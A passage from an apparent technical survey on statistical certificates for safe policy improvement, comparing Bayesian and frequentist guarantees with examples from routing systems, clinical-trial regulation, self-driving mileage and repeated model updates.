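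*Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes the criterion itself for ignoring both the average return and everything beyond the chosen percentile. Two routers that each have a 4% chance of exceeding the tolerance both pass at δ = 0.05, even if one would exceed it by a tenth of a point and the other by 30 points. A company that cares about the size of these losses can estimate it from the same draws.

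### Why credible regions are too large

Because the exact problem is hard to solve, many methods replace the posterior with a region and optimise for the worst environment inside it. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, build a credible region from posterior draws. For each state and action, they centre the region on the average transition probabilities and choose the smallest radius that leaves out at most a fraction δ/(|X||A|) of the draws. The worst-case return over the whole region is then a lower bound on the policy's true return with posterior probability 1 − δ.

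The bound is valid but usually too low. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a one-step example in which an action leads to one of three states with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior for the three probabilities is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1). At δ = 0.2, the credible region lets the probabilities differ from their posterior means by a total of 0.277. In the region's worst environment, the state with reward −1 has probability 0.18, so the guaranteed return is 0.025. Lobo and colleagues report a guarantee of 0.17 for the percentile criterion itself, although an exact calculation gives 0.15.

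Only the probability of the bad state affects the return, since the other two states give the same reward. But the region has to contain most of the draws, including those that differ mainly in how they divide probability between the two good states. This makes it wide in a direction that does not affect the return, and because it is equally wide in every direction, it also includes very pessimistic values for the bad state's probability. Under the posterior, that probability exceeds 0.18 only about 2% of the time, so a user who accepted a 20% risk gets a guarantee suited to a 2% risk.

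Petrik and Russell explain more generally that a region containing the whole true model gives a valid lower bound for every policy and every way of valuing the next states at once, but the user needs a bound only for the policy the algorithm returns. The region's excess width grows with the number of states. By Lobo and colleagues' formula for large samples, at a 5% level the credible region is at least 1.9 times too wide in some direction with 5 states, and 5 times too wide with 50.

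There are ways to shrink the region or avoid using one. Behzadian and colleagues make the region narrow in the directions that affect the return, which raised the guarantee from −0.06 to 0.16 in an earlier version of the same example. Petrik and Russell start with one estimate of each state's value, build a region that is safe for that estimate, and solve for a policy. They then add the new policy's value estimate to the list and rebuild the region, repeating until the result is safe. Lobo and colleagues do without a region. For each state and action, they compute the value of the next step in every posterior draw and take a low percentile of the results, then repeat until the values settle.

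The table gives some of Lobo and colleagues' results at δ = 0.05. Each figure is the 5th percentile of a policy's return over posterior models held back for testing, and higher is better. The Hoeffding region needs no prior and is the kind that Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh used.

| Problem | Hoeffding region | Credible region | Reshaped credible region | Percentile at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
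| Swimming up a river | 51.5 | 67.3 | 67.9 | 68.5 |
| Managing an inventory | 0 | 370 | 454 | 458 |
| Controlling a pest | −9,127 | −6,013 | −5,408 | −4,577 |

Most of the improvement on the first two problems came from using the posterior at all. On the river problem, the differences among the three Bayesian methods were within the margin of error. A soft-robust method, which also accounts for the average return, did slightly better on the inventory problem and worse on the other two.

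These test models came from the same posterior as the training models, so the scores don't measure what happens when the prior is wrong. Petrik and Russell's one-step experiments have a similar limit, because they drew the true environments from the prior. In those experiments, the Hoeffding and credible regions never gave a bound that was too high, although the allowed error rate was 5%. The version that adapts to the value estimates did so 5% of the time, but on complete decision problems its error rate was also zero. Credible regions improved greatly on Hoeffding regions when the prior contained real knowledge, such as the form of customer demand, but only slightly on the river problem, where the prior contained none.

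Dividing δ among all states and actions also means that few simulated draws determine the edge of each region. One of Petrik and Russell's problems had 20 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.1, so each region could leave out only one draw in 400. With the 1,000 draws they used, two or three determined each region's edge.

### Security scores in the Vietnam War

*Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2023) applied a posterior constraint to the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the American military used during the Vietnam War to rate the security of each region from 1 to 5. The system reduced 169 indicators to 20 scores and combined these through three levels of fixed tables. Air force commanders consulted the ratings when they chose targets, and regions rated least secure had the highest priority for air strikes. An earlier study by Dell and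 Querubin had found that the strikes were largely counterproductive.

The data covered 1,954 regions, of which commanders targeted 1,024 in the last quarter of 1969. The outcomes were measures of safety, economic conditions and civic life from January 1970. Jia and colleagues asked whether different tables would have led to better outcomes. They could not use importance weighting, because the old system always gave the same score to regions with the same indicators. Instead, they had to rely on a prior to estimate the effects of other scores, and they chose a Gaussian process, a distribution over curves under which regions with similar indicators respond similarly to a change of score.

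Their constraint differs from a certificate on average performance. For each region and each possible new score, they count the share of posterior draws in which the new score gives a worse expected outcome than the old one. They then average these shares over all regions, with zero for any region whose score does not change, and require

average posterior probability of a worse expected outcome ≤ ε

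The search selects the tables with the best expected outcome among those that satisfy this limit. Because the probabilities are computed from the draws before the search begins, the constraint is linear and the search avoids the main difficulty of the percentile criterion.

In a toy example from the paper, one group has an expected benefit of 10 with a variance of 100, and another has an expected benefit of 1 with a variance of 0.1. Maximising the expected outcome means treating both. The probability of harm is 16% in the first group and under 0.1% in the second, so treating both has an average risk of 8% if the groups are equally large. A limit of ε = 0.05 would rule that out and allow treating only the second group, despite its much smaller expected benefit.

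At ε = 0.1, the learned tables generally gave regions higher security scores, which would probably have meant fewer air strikes. The tables relied less on military factors and more on social and economic ones. When Jia and colleagues relearned all the tables with economic or civic outcomes as the goal, the weight on enemy military activity and presence fell especially sharply. A looser limit changed more table entries and raised the expected outcome.

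The direction of these changes agrees with Dell and Querubin's finding, but nobody could test the new tables on the war. The analysis also assumes that one region's score does not affect outcomes in another. If commanders had a fixed number of sorties to fly, raising one region's score might only have moved the bombs elsewhere. The limit applies to an average over all regions, so ε = 0.1 would allow tables that change the scores of one region in five, with a 50% chance of harm in each.

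### Defending and attacking a prior

Past candidates are a good source for a prior. Suppose the routing company has tested 30 earlier routers on 2,000 requests each, and their measured gains averaged −0.4 points with a standard deviation of 1.5. The variance of these measurements is 2.25, of which about 1.25 is test noise. The remaining variance is about 1, so the true gains have a standard deviation of about one point. With this prior, the probability that the new candidate is better than the baseline is 0.81, and the probability that it is within tolerance is 0.99.

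Data from thirty routers give only a rough estimate of the spread of the true gains, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.7 points. Over that range, the probability of being within tolerance stays close to 0.99, while the probability of a positive gain varies from 0.40 to 0.91. The company can therefore defend its certificate at ζ = 0.01 without settling the exact prior, but could not defend one at ζ = 0.

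A worse record of past candidates would change the decision. In the earlier risk-level example, 80% of candidates were one point worse than the baseline and the rest were 0.84 points better. With this prior, the candidate's measured gain of two points leaves a 16% probability that it is worse than the baseline, so it gets no certificate at δ = 0.05. Past candidates are a fair guide only if the new one comes from a similar process. If the company has changed its training method, or if only the most promising of its earlier routers were tested, a critic can reasonably reject the record.

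A critic can also ask how far the prior must move to change the decision. If the prior's standard deviation is one point, the certificate at ζ = 0.01 fails once the prior's centre is below about −1.2 points, which means believing before the test that 58% of candidates are unacceptable. With a prior centred on zero, a certificate at ζ = 0 requires a standard deviation of at least 2.6 points. Engineers who have seen many routers can judge whether either belief is reasonable, which is easier than arguing about priors in the abstract.

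A flat prior also needs justification, especially when the company used the test data to choose the candidate. The luckiest of the 100 useless routers in the earlier example showed a gain of about 2.8 points, and a flat prior would give it a 99% probability of being a real improvement. Ouyang, Gong and Bondell (2026), in *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood*, put a flat prior directly on the performance of each policy, which avoids modelling the environment. They applied the method to data imitating a trial of two diets for obese adolescents. The new policy chose a diet for each patient, and the baseline chose at random. The probability that the new policy raised the success rate by more than 10 percentage points was 0.92. But they had fitted the policy to the same patients, so its apparent success rate is probably too high, and the flat prior does not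 correct for that. Even without a correction, 0.92 is below the 0.95 needed to certify a gain of 10 points at δ = 0.05.

Some assumptions are hard to notice because they are part of the model's structure. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) re-examines an experiment by Caria and colleagues on helping people in Jordan find work. The original hierarchical Bayesian analysis assumed that a single policy was best, but several policies can tie if some people do equally well with or without help. Whitehouse and colleagues used a frequentist method that allows ties. Their estimates were generally more conservative, but they still found that Syrian refugees did better when the choice of help depended on the person. That finding is more convincing because it holds without assuming a single best policy.

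An error in the model of the data can distort a certificate more than a poor prior can. Suppose the company's 2,000 test requests were 200 distinct requests, each repeated ten times. The standard error would then be 3.5 points instead of 1.1. With a flat prior, the probability that the candidate is within tolerance would fall from 0.996 to 0.80, too low to certify it. Trying other reasonable priors in the original calculation would not have revealed the problem, because every version treated the requests as independent.

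*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates a policy's value by running it in models drawn from the posterior, and proposes using the spread of the results as one check for a misspecified model. A wide spread is a useful warning, but a narrow one is weak evidence that the model is right, since a wrong model fitted to plenty of data can also produce a narrow spread. A more informative check is to predict the baseline's performance on held-out logged data and compare the prediction with the actual result. If the model cannot reproduce the baseline's results, there is no reason to trust its predictions for the candidate. A model that passes this check may still be wrong about actions the baseline rarely took.

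## Deciding between a Bayesian and a frequentist certificate

On the routing company's 2,000 test requests, the t bound and the flat-prior posterior give the same lower bound on the candidate's gain, +0.16 points, so the company would make the same decision with either. But the two kinds of certificate guarantee different things, and they can lead to different decisions when data are scarce, failures are rare or the prior is strong.

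### What each one guarantees

A frequentist procedure certifies a bad candidate on at most a fraction δ of datasets, whatever the environment. This guarantee needs no prior, but it does not determine how many of the certified candidates are bad.

A Bayesian certificate limits exactly that. The analyst certifies a candidate only if its posterior probability of failure, P(fails | D), is at most δ. Therefore

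Pr( fails | certified ) = average of P( fails | D ) over the datasets that lead to a certificate ≤ δ

If several numbers are all at most δ, their average is also at most δ. The average here is over environments drawn from the prior and datasets drawn from those environments, so the result holds only if the prior describes the candidates that actually arrive.

The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, draws the same distinction. A frequentist false positive rate is conditional on the treatment not working, while a Bayesian one is conditional on the trial reaching a positive conclusion.

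The difference is large in the earlier example, where 80% of candidates are one point worse than the baseline and the rest are 0.84 points better. Out of 1,000 candidates tested on 2,000 requests each, the frequentist test at δ = 0.05 certifies 100 good ones and 40 bad ones. A Bayesian rule that uses the true proportions as its prior requires a measured gain of 2.9 points, compared with 0.84 for the frequentist test. On average, it certifies about 7 good candidates and 0.2 bad ones. With 8,000 requests per candidate, the Bayesian rule certifies about 125 good ones and one bad one.

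Someone about to deploy a router wants to know how likely that particular router is to be bad, and only the Bayesian certificate gives that probability. However, the Bayesian certificate may not be valid if the company's prior beliefs about its candidate routers are wrong, while the frequentist certificate still is.

### How a wrong prior raises the error rate

Suppose the company's prior for the gain is normal, with centre m and standard deviation s, and the test has a standard error of e. The company certifies a candidate if the posterior probability of a loss greater than ζ is at most 0.05. A candidate exactly at the tolerance then passes with probability

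Pr( Z > 1.645 × √(1 + e²/s²) − (m + ζ) × e/s² )

where Z is a standard normal variable. The first term makes the rule stricter, because the prior pulls a good test result back towards its centre. The second makes it more lenient whenever the prior's centre is above −ζ. As the data accumulate, e shrinks towards zero and the probability approaches 5%.

The table gives this probability for ζ = 0.01, with the priors in points.

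| Prior for the gain | 2,000 requests | 8,000 requests | 200,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Centre −1, s.d. 1 | 0.7% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| Centre 0, s.d. 1 | 8.9% | 9.3% | 6.1% |
| Centre +1, s.d. 1 | 41% | 22% | 7.6% |
| Centre 0, s.d. 0.5 | 67% | 41% | 11% |

With the prior in the last row, the company would certify a candidate that measured 1.4 points worse than the baseline. This is justified if the prior is right, because only about 2% of candidates would then be worse than the baseline by more than the tolerance. The decision stays within the Bayesian risk limit even though the frequentist risk, at 67%, exceeds its limit.

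If the prior is wrong, the Bayesian limit can fail too. Suppose the company uses the prior with centre 0 and standard deviation 1. If its candidates' true gains really have that distribution, about 1.9% of its certificates are wrong. If the gains are centred on −1 instead, about 10% are wrong, twice the stated limit of 5%. The frequentist test would then have about 7.5% of its certificates wrong, but it sets no limit on that share.

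More data reduce the error slowly, and can increase it at first. In the third row, the error rises slightly between 2,000 and 8,000 requests because the rule initially relaxes faster than the prior loses influence. A company therefore cannot assume that a few thousand requests have made its prior harmless.

### Selection and early stopping

The two approaches also treat selection differently. If the company picks the best of 100 routers on the test data, a frequentist test needs a correction for the other 99. A Bayesian with the right prior needs no separate correction, because the prior already accounts for selection and the derivation covers every certified candidate, however the company found it. Under a flat prior, the luckiest of the 100 useless routers had a 99% probability of being an improvement. With a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of half a point, the probability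 is 85%, too low for a certificate at ζ = 0 and δ = 0.05.

Early stopping works in a similar way. Suppose the company checks its results after every 400 requests and stops as soon as the candidate passes. Over five checks, a router exactly at the tolerance has about a 13% chance of passing, whether the company uses the ordinary t bound or a flat-prior posterior. With unlimited checks, it would eventually pass. The average Bayesian guarantee still holds if the prior is right, because a posterior probability depends on the data and not on the reason for stopping. A frequentist guarantee requires a test designed for repeated checks.

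The FDA advises sponsors who use Bayesian methods to specify success criteria for each interim decision. If they want to control the frequentist error rate, it suggests a sceptical prior as an alternative to changing the decision rule. Such a prior offsets early lucky results, so stopping early takes stronger evidence. The FDA also warns that the sample is effectively small at an early check, so the prior has more influence.

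### A thousand trials without a failure

Suppose a system completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1000, which equals 5% at p = 0.00299, the 95% frequentist upper bound. With a uniform prior on p, the posterior is a beta distribution whose 95% upper bound solves (1 − p)^1001 = 0.05, which also gives 0.00299. Both are close to the rule of thumb 3/n.

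The agreement depends on that prior. The Jeffreys prior, also standard for an analyst with no information, puts more weight on rates near zero and gives a bound of 0.0019. A system with a failure rate of 0.002 has a 13.5% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, so for that system the bound is too low that often instead of 5% of the time.

A confident prior has a much larger effect. Suppose the engineers expect one failure in 10,000 trials and express this as a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9,999. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.00030 before the test and 0.00027 after 1,000 trials without a failure, so the test has contributed almost nothing. A system with a true failure rate of 0.0003 would get this bound, which is too low, 74% of the time. A test of 1,000 trials without a failure is likely at a rate of either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 3,000, so it barely distinguishes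 these rates. If the system had an ordinary success rate of 80%, failures would soon have contradicted an optimistic prior.

A bound of 0.003 may also be too weak to certify improvement. If the baseline is known to fail once in 1,000 trials, then 1,000 trials of the learned policy without a failure support a certificate only if the tolerance ζ is at least 0.002, which would allow the failure rate to triple.

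### Driverless miles and conservative Bayesian inference

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of this problem. American drivers have about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. By the same calculation as for the 1,000 trials, a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock's study for the research organisation RAND made this figure familiar. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) agree that road testing alone requires infeasible mileage, but object that such analyses ignore everything engineers know before the test.

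Their remedy is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers can rarely justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible accident rate, but they may be able to justify one statement, such as 90% confidence that the fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the safety claim the least support given the data.

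With no deaths, that prior puts 90% of its probability at the upper end of the engineers' range, ε, and the other 10% just above the human rate, p. After n miles, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

0.9e^(−nε) / ( 0.9e^(−nε) + 0.1e^(−np) )

The posterior confidence reaches 95% when n = ln(19/9)/(p − ε), or about 69 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares this figure with 275 million miles. The entire saving comes from the engineers' 90% prior confidence. The method protects against optimism in the parts of the prior they left unstated, but not against a mistaken 90%.

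A single death changes the comparison because it counts most heavily against the lowest accident rates. The least favourable prior therefore now puts the 90% at the lowest rate the engineers consider possible. If that is one death per 100 billion miles, the car needs about 710 million miles in total, compared with 435 million for the frequentist bound. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* reports a more extreme case, based on a RAND scenario of 4.97 billion miles in which about 43 deaths are expected. With 43 deaths, the conservative method requires 10 to 20 times more miles than the classical method or the uniform and Jeffreys priors. It is reasonable to require many more miles when the data contradict the engineers' claim that the car is very safe, but an increase this large partly reflects how far the worst-case prior can move.

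Suppose a company's cars have driven 270 million miles without a human driver. At the average human rate, they would have had about three fatal accidents. Even if they had none, the distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles required, and one death would raise the requirement to 435 million. Injury crashes are much more frequent than deaths, so the same mileage supports a far stronger conclusion about them, but a reduction in injuries does not establish an equal reduction in deaths.

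Adding up the miles also assumes they all come from the same policy. Zhao and colleagues used models that allow for software updates to analyse 51 months of Waymo's public road tests of self-driving cars. A certificate for the current software can count miles driven by earlier versions only if the company can defend the assumption that the updates did not make the software worse.

### What the SPIBB proofs support

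Papers on safe policy improvement do not always prove the kind of certificate they describe. SPIBB's theorem supports a frequentist certificate, although Laroche and colleagues begin with a requirement on the posterior distribution over environments and call the bounds Bayesian. Their proof uses no prior. It relies only on a bound on the errors in the estimated transition probabilities that holds with probability 1 − δ over datasets.

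A complete frequentist proof must also account for the random number of visits to each state-action pair, because the usual bound applies only when that number is fixed in advance. Covering every possible number of visits adds a logarithmic term, which is small compared with the 2^|X| already in the formula.

The theorem also implies a bound on the posterior probability of failure, but a weaker one than the opening requirement. If the procedure errs on at most a fraction δ of datasets in every environment, its average error rate over any prior is also at most δ, and so is the posterior probability of failure averaged over all datasets. For a particular dataset, that probability can be much higher. By Markov's inequality, it can reach 10δ on up to a tenth of datasets. At δ = 0.05, a user could therefore hold a valid frequentist certificate for a policy that, given the data and a reasonable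 prior, has an even chance of being unacceptable.

In their repaired Soft-SPIBB theorem, Scholl and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by writing the probability as P_D and stating that the dataset is random, so their guarantee is clearly frequentist. DUIPI, which they test alongside it, is closer to a Bayesian method because it uses a Dirichlet prior for the transitions. They check both methods in the frequentist sense, using 10,000 runs on one problem with the environment fixed and the data varied. DUIPI's good result is encouraging, but it does not show that the prior suits other environments.

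Wienhöft and colleagues prove one frequentist guarantee and one Bayesian guarantee. Their two-successor formula, like SPIBB, uses a bound that needs no prior. Their tighter formula, which reduced the requirement from 21 million to 16 million visits in the earlier example, places a uniform prior on each yes-or-no transition and takes an interval from the posterior. They describe both guarantees as holding with probability 1 − δ, but for the second, this is a probability under the posterior.

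The difference between the two readings matters when there are few visits. Suppose a transition has a true probability of 0.5, the data contain 10 visits, and the risk level is 0.05. The interval method then allows the observed frequency to be off by at most 0.27. Frequencies of 0.2 or less and 0.8 or more fall outside that margin, so the error rate is 11% rather than 5%. With 1,000 visits, the error rate is about 5.4%, and with the millions of visits the formula requires, the two readings are practically the same. The tighter formula therefore approximates a frequentist bound well at the sample sizes needed for a useful certificate, but not at the tuned thresholds of about 10 visits that people use in practice.

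Wienhöft and colleagues also show how to replace the uniform prior with other beta distributions. A stronger prior, equivalent to more imaginary observations, narrows the interval and so reduces the data requirement, but it also moves the certificate further from a frequentist guarantee.

### Bayesian rules with a controlled error rate

A company can use a Bayesian rule and still control its frequentist error rate by choosing the prior to suit the bound. *Near-optimal Bayesian Solution For Unknown Discrete Markov Decision Process* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and Basu, 2019) uses a beta prior with parameters 1 and 0 for an upper bound on a probability, which amounts to adding one imaginary occurrence of the event, and parameters 0 and 1 for a lower bound, which amounts to adding one imaginary non-occurrence. The resulting posterior bounds are identical to the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard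 frequentist interval that is valid for every true probability. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound p solves (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, as before.

They use these bounds in an algorithm that learns by exploring, and prove a limit on its total loss that holds with high probability in every environment of the kind they study. Most earlier Bayesian algorithms for this problem had guarantees only on average over the prior. However, someone who uses different priors for the upper and lower bounds is not describing a single set of beliefs. The posterior here is a way to compute a good frequentist interval, and the user cannot read it as the probability that a particular policy is safe.

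The other approach keeps the prior and adjusts the required posterior probability. The FDA writes a typical Bayesian criterion as

Pr( d > a ) > c

where d is the treatment effect, a is the smallest acceptable effect and c is the required probability. For a non-inferiority trial, a comes from the margin. The sponsor can then choose c so that an ineffective drug passes at most 2.5% of the time, the usual limit in American drug trials. Simple designs allow an exact calculation, while complicated ones need simulated trials covering the plausible range of conditions.

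With a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of one point, the routing company would have to raise c from 0.95 to 0.967 to lower its false acceptance rate to 5%. With a standard deviation of half a point, it would have to raise c to 0.994. In both cases, the candidate then passes if its measured gain is at least 0.84 points, which is the ordinary frequentist test. For a single test of fixed size, calibrating c this way removes the prior's influence on the decision, although the company still gets a posterior probability to report.

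The FDA therefore recommends calibration mainly where the prior is not meant to contribute information, as in some adaptive trials or analyses with a noninformative prior. If the prior summarises relevant earlier evidence, the sponsor can instead agree with the agency to interpret the posterior directly. If the posterior probability that the drug is effective is 0.98, the probability that it is ineffective is 0.02, and the sponsor and agency decide whether that is small enough. They can also derive the criterion from the losses caused by each kind of error.

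### What regulators ask for

The FDA's conditions for a direct reading would also suit a company's own certificates. The sponsor must fix and justify the prior in advance, and show how the trial would perform if the prior were wrong. The simulations draw the true effects from one distribution, the design prior, and analyse the data with another, the analysis prior. In the routing calculation, centring the design prior one point below the analysis prior raised the share of wrong certificates from 1.9% to 10%. The FDA asks for pessimistic design priors and for scenarios in which the drug has no effect.

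The FDA has accepted informative priors in practice. The main analysis of the final trial of Rebyota, a treatment to prevent recurrent *C. difficile* infection, incorporated data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial, and the agency approved the product in 2022. Sponsors have most often proposed such priors for children's medicines and rare diseases, where a conventional trial may be impractical. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, argues that the draft permits Bayesian methods but also expects sponsors to justify the success criteria, the priors and the computation.

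European regulators are at an earlier stage. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) lists questions for future guidance, including how to assess error control without frequentist inference and how much weight the prior carries relative to the new data. EFSPI's notes from a May meeting with the agency (2026) record continuing concern about Type I error in Bayesian applications. According to the notes, sponsors need a justification specific to their own decision, and citing published papers is generally not enough. A company that hopes to satisfy an outside reviewer with a Bayesian certificate should therefore expect to report its frequentist error rate as well.

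### PAC-Bayes certificates

PAC-Bayes bounds have a Bayesian name but give a frequentist guarantee. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The user chooses a distribution ρ₀ over policies before seeing the data, and afterwards may choose any other distribution ρ. Running the result means drawing a policy at random from ρ. If every loss is between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over datasets of N independent cases, every ρ satisfies

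kl( average observed loss, average true loss ) ≤ ( KL(ρ, ρ₀) + ln(2√N/δ) ) / N

Lowercase kl measures how far apart two probabilities are, and uppercase KL measures how far ρ is from ρ₀. Researchers call ρ₀ the prior and ρ the posterior, but neither describes beliefs about the environment, and ρ need not be derived from ρ₀ by Bayes's rule.

A bad prior makes this bound wider but not invalid. Suppose a randomised router fails on 20% of 2,000 requests and δ is 0.05. If training left the router at the prior ρ₀, the upper bound on its true failure rate is 23.6%. If training moved it a distance of 50 from ρ₀, the bound is 30.6%. Although the bound is wider, the company can use the same data for training and certification because the guarantee holds for every ρ at once.

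Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) applied these bounds to reinforcement learning in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*. They trained policies to move five kinds of simulated robot, then ran each frozen policy for 100 episodes. They fitted neural networks to predict the policy's return and computed upper bounds on the prediction error at δ = 0.025. To tighten the bounds, they divided the data into up to six parts and used the distribution learned from each part as the prior for the next. For a simulated humanoid, using six parts gave bounds about as tight as simpler bounds computed from twice as much data. For well-trained policies, the correlation between the bound and the error on 100 new episodes was above 0.9 in almost all environments.

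A correlation shows that larger bounds go with larger errors, but it doesn't show that the bounds hold 97.5% of the time. The theory also requires independent data, and successive steps of a robot's run are closely related. Tasdighi and colleagues thinned the data to reduce this dependence, which makes the guarantee more plausible but doesn't fully establish it.

Their certificate also does not establish improvement, because a policy whose return is easy to predict can still be worse than the baseline. To certify improvement, a user would have to define the loss by comparing the two policies, for example as 1 when the baseline does better on a request, 0 when the candidate does better, and one half when they tie. An average true loss below one half would then mean the candidate is better. For a candidate that already exists, the paired test on fresh requests is simpler and usually tighter.

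### Which to choose

A frequentist certificate is the better choice when the people relying on it do not share the company's prior or have reason to distrust it. For example, a vendor selling a router should not also supply the prior used to certify it. A frequentist certificate is also better when the company will use one procedure for years on candidates from changing sources, because a prior based on past candidates can become outdated without anyone noticing. If test requests are easy to obtain, the company loses little by not using a prior.

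A Bayesian certificate is more useful when the decision-maker also bears the losses, good records of similar candidates exist, and more data would be expensive or slow to collect. It also suits a company deciding whether this one candidate is worth deploying, because the posterior can be used directly to calculate costs. The prior needs to come from evidence other than the test, and the decision should stay the same under reasonable changes to the prior. A flat prior meets neither condition when the company has also used the test data to select the candidate.

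Neither kind of certificate can make up for missing evidence about rare and severe failures. If the available trials could not reveal an unacceptable failure rate, the assurance has to come from other evidence, such as the system's design or tests of its components. With conservative Bayesian inference, the company at least has to state how much of its claim depends on that other evidence.

The routing company can require both certificates without dividing δ between them, because a candidate must pass both. Its 30 earlier routers support a prior centred on −0.4 points with a standard deviation of one point. Under that prior, the posterior requirement at ζ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 is a measured gain of at least 1.01 points, compared with 0.84 for the frequentist test. Requiring both lowers the chance that a router exactly as good as the baseline passes from 23% to 18%. The current candidate passes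 both, with a measured gain of two points.

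## Certifying many candidates or repeated updates

The routing company deploys its certified candidate, which becomes the new baseline, and the engineers start training the next router. They may test 20 routers over two years. Each test has up to a 5% chance of certifying an unacceptable router, so the chance of at least one wrong certification can grow with every test. Each certificate also allows a loss of up to one point from the current baseline, and these losses can add up over successive updates.

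### How the risk of error adds up

The chance of at least one false acceptance in k tests is at most the sum of the separate chances:

Pr( at least one false acceptance ) ≤ kδ

With 20 tests at δ = 0.05, the upper limit on the chance of at least one false certification is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so it guarantees nothing about the series as a whole. If every candidate were just beyond the tolerance and the tests were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

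Thomas and colleagues (2015) describe Daedalus, an algorithm that repeatedly collects data with the best policy it has accepted so far, proposes a candidate and tests it. They put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ, however large k is. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to kδ. The true risk may be lower, but nobody had proved that the smaller limit 1 − (1 − δ)^k holds for Daedalus, because its rounds share training data and are not independent.

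Daedalus discards its test data whenever it accepts a policy. A variant, Daedalus2, keeps them, so its test set grows with every round. But old test results then affect which policy collects the next training data, and those data shape the next candidate. The candidate therefore depends partly on the data that will test it, which can bias the test in its favour. Thomas and colleagues recommend Daedalus2 anyway, because they expect little bias and a big benefit from the larger test set. The low error rates in their repeated experiments all came from Daedalus2, which is reassuring for those problems, but the proof covers Daedalus2 only until its first change of policy.

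### Dividing the risk over a series

A company that can easily withdraw a bad router may be content to limit the risk of each test. If it has promised customers that no update will make the service worse, it needs a limit for the whole series. With a known maximum of K tests, it can run each one at δ/K. An open-ended series needs levels that decline fast enough for their sum to stay within δ, such as

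δ_k = 6δ / (π²k²)

which works because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Another choice is δ/(k(k + 1)). Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, prove that any such schedule keeps the chance of ever accepting a non-improving update at or below δ. The tests need not be independent, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it. Testing every candidate on fresh data meets that condition.

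The table divides a total risk of 0.05. Under the normal approximation, the request counts give 80% power to certify a true gain of two points at ζ = 0.01. A single test at δ = 0.05 would need 1,700 requests.

| Round | Equal split over 20 tests | Requests | Declining schedule | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 3,700 | 0.030 | 2,050 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 3,700 | 0.0076 | 2,950 |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 3,700 | 0.0012 | 4,150 |
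| 10 | 0.0025 | 3,700 | 0.00030 | 5,050 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 3,700 | 0.000076 | 5,950 |

The declining schedule allows more risk per round only in the first three rounds. By round 20 it has used 97% of the total risk, but the company can go on testing indefinitely. Failed tests count too, and restarting the project does not reset k. Engineers can screen any number of candidates on other data without using any of the risk.

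If the number of observations per test stays fixed, later tests lose most of their power. Wu and colleagues calculated this for a test limited to 512 observations, each +1 or −1, with a true average of 0.10. Its power was 28.7% at a level of 0.05 but 4.6% at the tenth test's level, set by δ/(k(k + 1)). Even the best possible test with 512 observations would have only 14.6% power at the tenth test's level.

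Statisticians call this problem alpha-death. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) avoids it by limiting the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, such as the last 15 rounds. Risk allocated to a test becomes available again when that test leaves the window. The guarantee covers any one window but not the software's whole history.

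Limiting the risk of error across a whole series of updates can also do more harm than good. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 series of 40 rounds in each of four settings. Testing every candidate at 0.05 led to at least one non-improving update in 3.4% to 4.0% of series, and the declining schedule reduced this to 0.2% or less. But almost all the errors it prevented were updates that made no difference, and it accepted fewer useful updates while using more data.

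### Tests that can be checked at any time

The company may also want to check a test's results as they arrive, but doing so raises the error rate of an ordinary test. E-values make continuous checking possible. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. For a certificate, the null hypothesis is that the candidate is unacceptable.

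Such a number can rarely be large when the candidate is bad. If it reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would push its average above 1. Therefore

Pr( E ≥ 1/δ ) ≤ δ

which is Markov's inequality.

The imaginary wealth in the earlier bets on logged requests was an e-value, so a wealth of 20 was enough to certify at δ = 0.05. A paired test allows a simpler bet, which *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts. The tester ignores ties and multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ when the candidate wins a disagreement and by 1 − λ when it loses one. A candidate that is no better than the baseline wins at most half of the disagreements, so the expected wealth cannot grow.

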